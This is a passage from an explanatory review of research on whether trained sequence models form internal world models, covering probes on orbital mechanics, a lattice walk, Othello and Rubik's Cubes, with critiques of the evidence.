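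Vafa, Chang and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples were drawn at random from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The changing formulas therefore show only that the program could not find a stable fit. A better check would be to test whether the formula from one sample predicts the network's answers in another.

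The force task is also difficult because the force depends on the planet's mass, which usually can't be worked out from its positions. A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same path around a star. The researchers partly made up for this by including the force at two points of each test orbit in the training data, but the network then had to learn a separate scale for every system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be worked out from the motion. It did no better, so hidden masses are not the whole explanation.

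Three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, also did poorly when they were given ten of the 450 forces in each system and had to predict the rest. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces. But force times r² is constant within each system, so a model that used this pattern could have solved the task with simple arithmetic.

### Predicting orbits without forces

A network can fail to predict forces and still have a world model of orbits. A planet's ellipse, its position on the ellipse and its speed there are enough to predict its future path. A network that tracked these would have a world model in the sense used here, though not a Newtonian one.

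Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that networks can learn either kind of model. They trained new transformers on simulated orbits, representing positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens and adding some noise to the inputs. When the context included 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it included just two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

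The reason is that two positions don't determine the ellipse unless the network also knows how gravity works. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, or force divided by mass. The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the network has to supply the third. With 100 positions, it can continue the curve instead, and the networks that could do this made more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based networks to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

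They also blame the original network's failure on how it represented positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. A linear probe of its input vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and forces are hard to compute without accurate distances. But the probe used only the vectors that enter the first layer. Later layers may represent positions more accurately, and the network's nearly perfect predictions suggest that they do.

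In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) came closer to repeating the force test. They fine-tuned several orbit transformers on 25 force labels per orbit. Some had also learned to predict how their internal representation of a planet would change from one moment to the next. In some comparisons, this extra training helped the networks learn forces, including the direction of the force after a change in the star's mass. However, better estimates of physical quantities did not always produce better long-range forecasts.

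### Lattices and Othello

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested networks on a "lattice", a line of five positions on which a walker steps left, steps right or stays put. The table shows some of their results for the lattice and Othello. The "before" results come from networks that began fine-tuning with random weights, and the "after" results come from networks first trained on next-token prediction. The RNN, LSTM and Mamba-2 are recurrent designs.

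| Network | Measure | Lattice, before | Lattice, after | Othello, before | Othello, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Respecting | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Transformer | Distinguishing | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| RNN | Respecting | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| RNN | Distinguishing | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | Respecting | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| LSTM | Distinguishing | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
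| Mamba-2 | Respecting | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Mamba-2 | Distinguishing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

On the lattice, every network's top choice was always legal. But staying put is legal everywhere, so a network that always chose "stay" regardless of the walker's position would also score 100%.

In both versions of the paper, the transformer trained on Othello scored no better on Othello boards than the untrained one. In one version, the Othello networks trained on only 7.7 million tokens, and their top choices were legal about 90% of the time. In the version that the table follows, they trained on 20 million games, and the transformer's top choice was legal 99.9% of the time, so poor training does not explain the result.

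The untrained transformer may have scored well for a reason unrelated to the board. All the test histories came from 210 openings that used the same ten moves in different orders, which the researchers chose so that a network that ignored order couldn't tell the boards apart. But they also tested the first one to nine moves of each opening, where different boards often have different squares occupied. A network that registered only which moves had occurred would treat all histories of the same board alike and still separate many different boards. An untrained transformer may work roughly like this, since attention with random weights tends to average its inputs. An untrained RNN is more sensitive to order, which would explain its much lower score for respecting state.

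The trained transformer's response to more labels is better evidence that it was not extending them by board. A network that labelled by board would respect state perfectly however many labels it received, but the transformer's score for respecting state fell from 0.86 with ten labelled examples to 0.58 with 500. Its score for distinguishing state rose from 0.36 to 0.85. It seems to have gone from giving most histories the same label to learning labels for individual histories.

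Results on more natural questions are much better. Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and a similar question about the edges. Earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first question, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. The first question depends on the colours of discs all over the board, so the network must have carried over much information about them. Random labels are harder to learn because two boards that differ by one disc can have opposite labels.

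The paper states that networks with better probe scores also do better on these questions, but it reports the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three questions, so networks with better combined scores tended to do worse. The combined score is the score for respecting state divided by one minus the score for distinguishing state. The untrained RNN has by far the best combined score because it separates nearly all boards, which makes the denominator very small. But it barely respects state, and it was worst or nearly worst on all three questions. These correlations therefore don't support using the probe to predict how well a network will learn new tasks.

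### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues suggest, based on two pieces of evidence, that the networks have a coarse state that does not distinguish between boards with the same legal moves.

First, they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. Vafa describes this as building "enough of" the board to find the next legal moves. The match is probably not just luck, because changing a single disc often changes the legal moves, as in the editing experiments. But the discs that matter least for the next move may also be the hardest to track, for example because they have flipped many times. Comparing the networks' mistakes with random mistakes on discs that flip as often would help distinguish these explanations.

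Second, they split the score for distinguishing states into two parts. The transformer scored 0.63 for pairs of Othello boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. On the lattice, where positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves, the scores were 0.71 and 0.63, respectively. A network that distinguished states only by their legal moves would score 0 on pairs that share them, so the merging is only partial.

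Boards with the same legal moves are also likely to be similar in other ways. For instance, they usually come from the same stage of the game. On the lattice, positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for other pairs. A network that simply treated similar states alike would produce the same gap. A fairer comparison would match pairs of boards by move number and by how many discs differ.

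If the merging is real, both accounts can explain it. A world model might be only as detailed as next-token training required, and a bundle of heuristics for finding legal moves would not need to separate boards with the same legal moves. A transformer can use a coarse state because it can read the whole history again at every move and work out a disc's colour when it becomes relevant, whereas a recurrent network has to carry that information forward. This may be why the transformer scored lowest of the five designs at separating states with the same legal moves, both in Othello and on the lattice.

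A transformer can also represent the full state in some layers and a coarse one in the last. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the network needs to remember the first bit to predict the third.

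Here the model needs what Teoh and colleagues call a belief state, a summary of the history that is as good as the full history for predicting the whole future. Shai and colleagues could recover these states accurately from all the layers together but not from the last layer alone. Distances between the recovered states matched distances between the true states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

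If an Othello network discards detail in the same way, a new output attached to its last layer would receive only a coarse version of the board, even though earlier layers contained the full board. Researchers could check this by attaching the new output to each layer in turn.

### Whether fine-tuning uses the state

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that poor behaviour alone can't show that a network lacks a robust world model. Researchers must either examine the network's internals or explain why their test draws out everything the network can do. The inductive bias probe doesn't clearly meet this standard, because fine-tuning could damage the internal board or find an easier way to fit the new labels.

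Gradual damage is unlikely, since the transformer's scores hardly changed between 50 and 500 steps of fine-tuning. It is more plausible that the transformer bypasses the board. The board inside Othello-GPT is easy to decode, and *How High Is 0.6?* reports that it tracks flips as well as where each player placed discs. A linear probe closed 92% of the gap between a board without any flips and a perfect one. Activation edits show that Othello-GPT uses its board to choose moves, but it might not use the board for a new task. Researchers could test this by editing the board inside a fine-tuned network and checking whether its answer to the new question changes.

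Some evidence suggests that a better internal representation of the world's state helps later learning. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes. Some learned only to choose moves, while others also learned to predict the cube's state. Learning to predict the state made the state easier to decode and edit inside the network, and these networks gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. When the amount of fine-tuning was the same, the accuracy of a probe for the cube's state strongly predicted the gain. But when the total amount of data was fixed, the networks did best if only a small share was used to learn the state first and the rest was used to practise the task.
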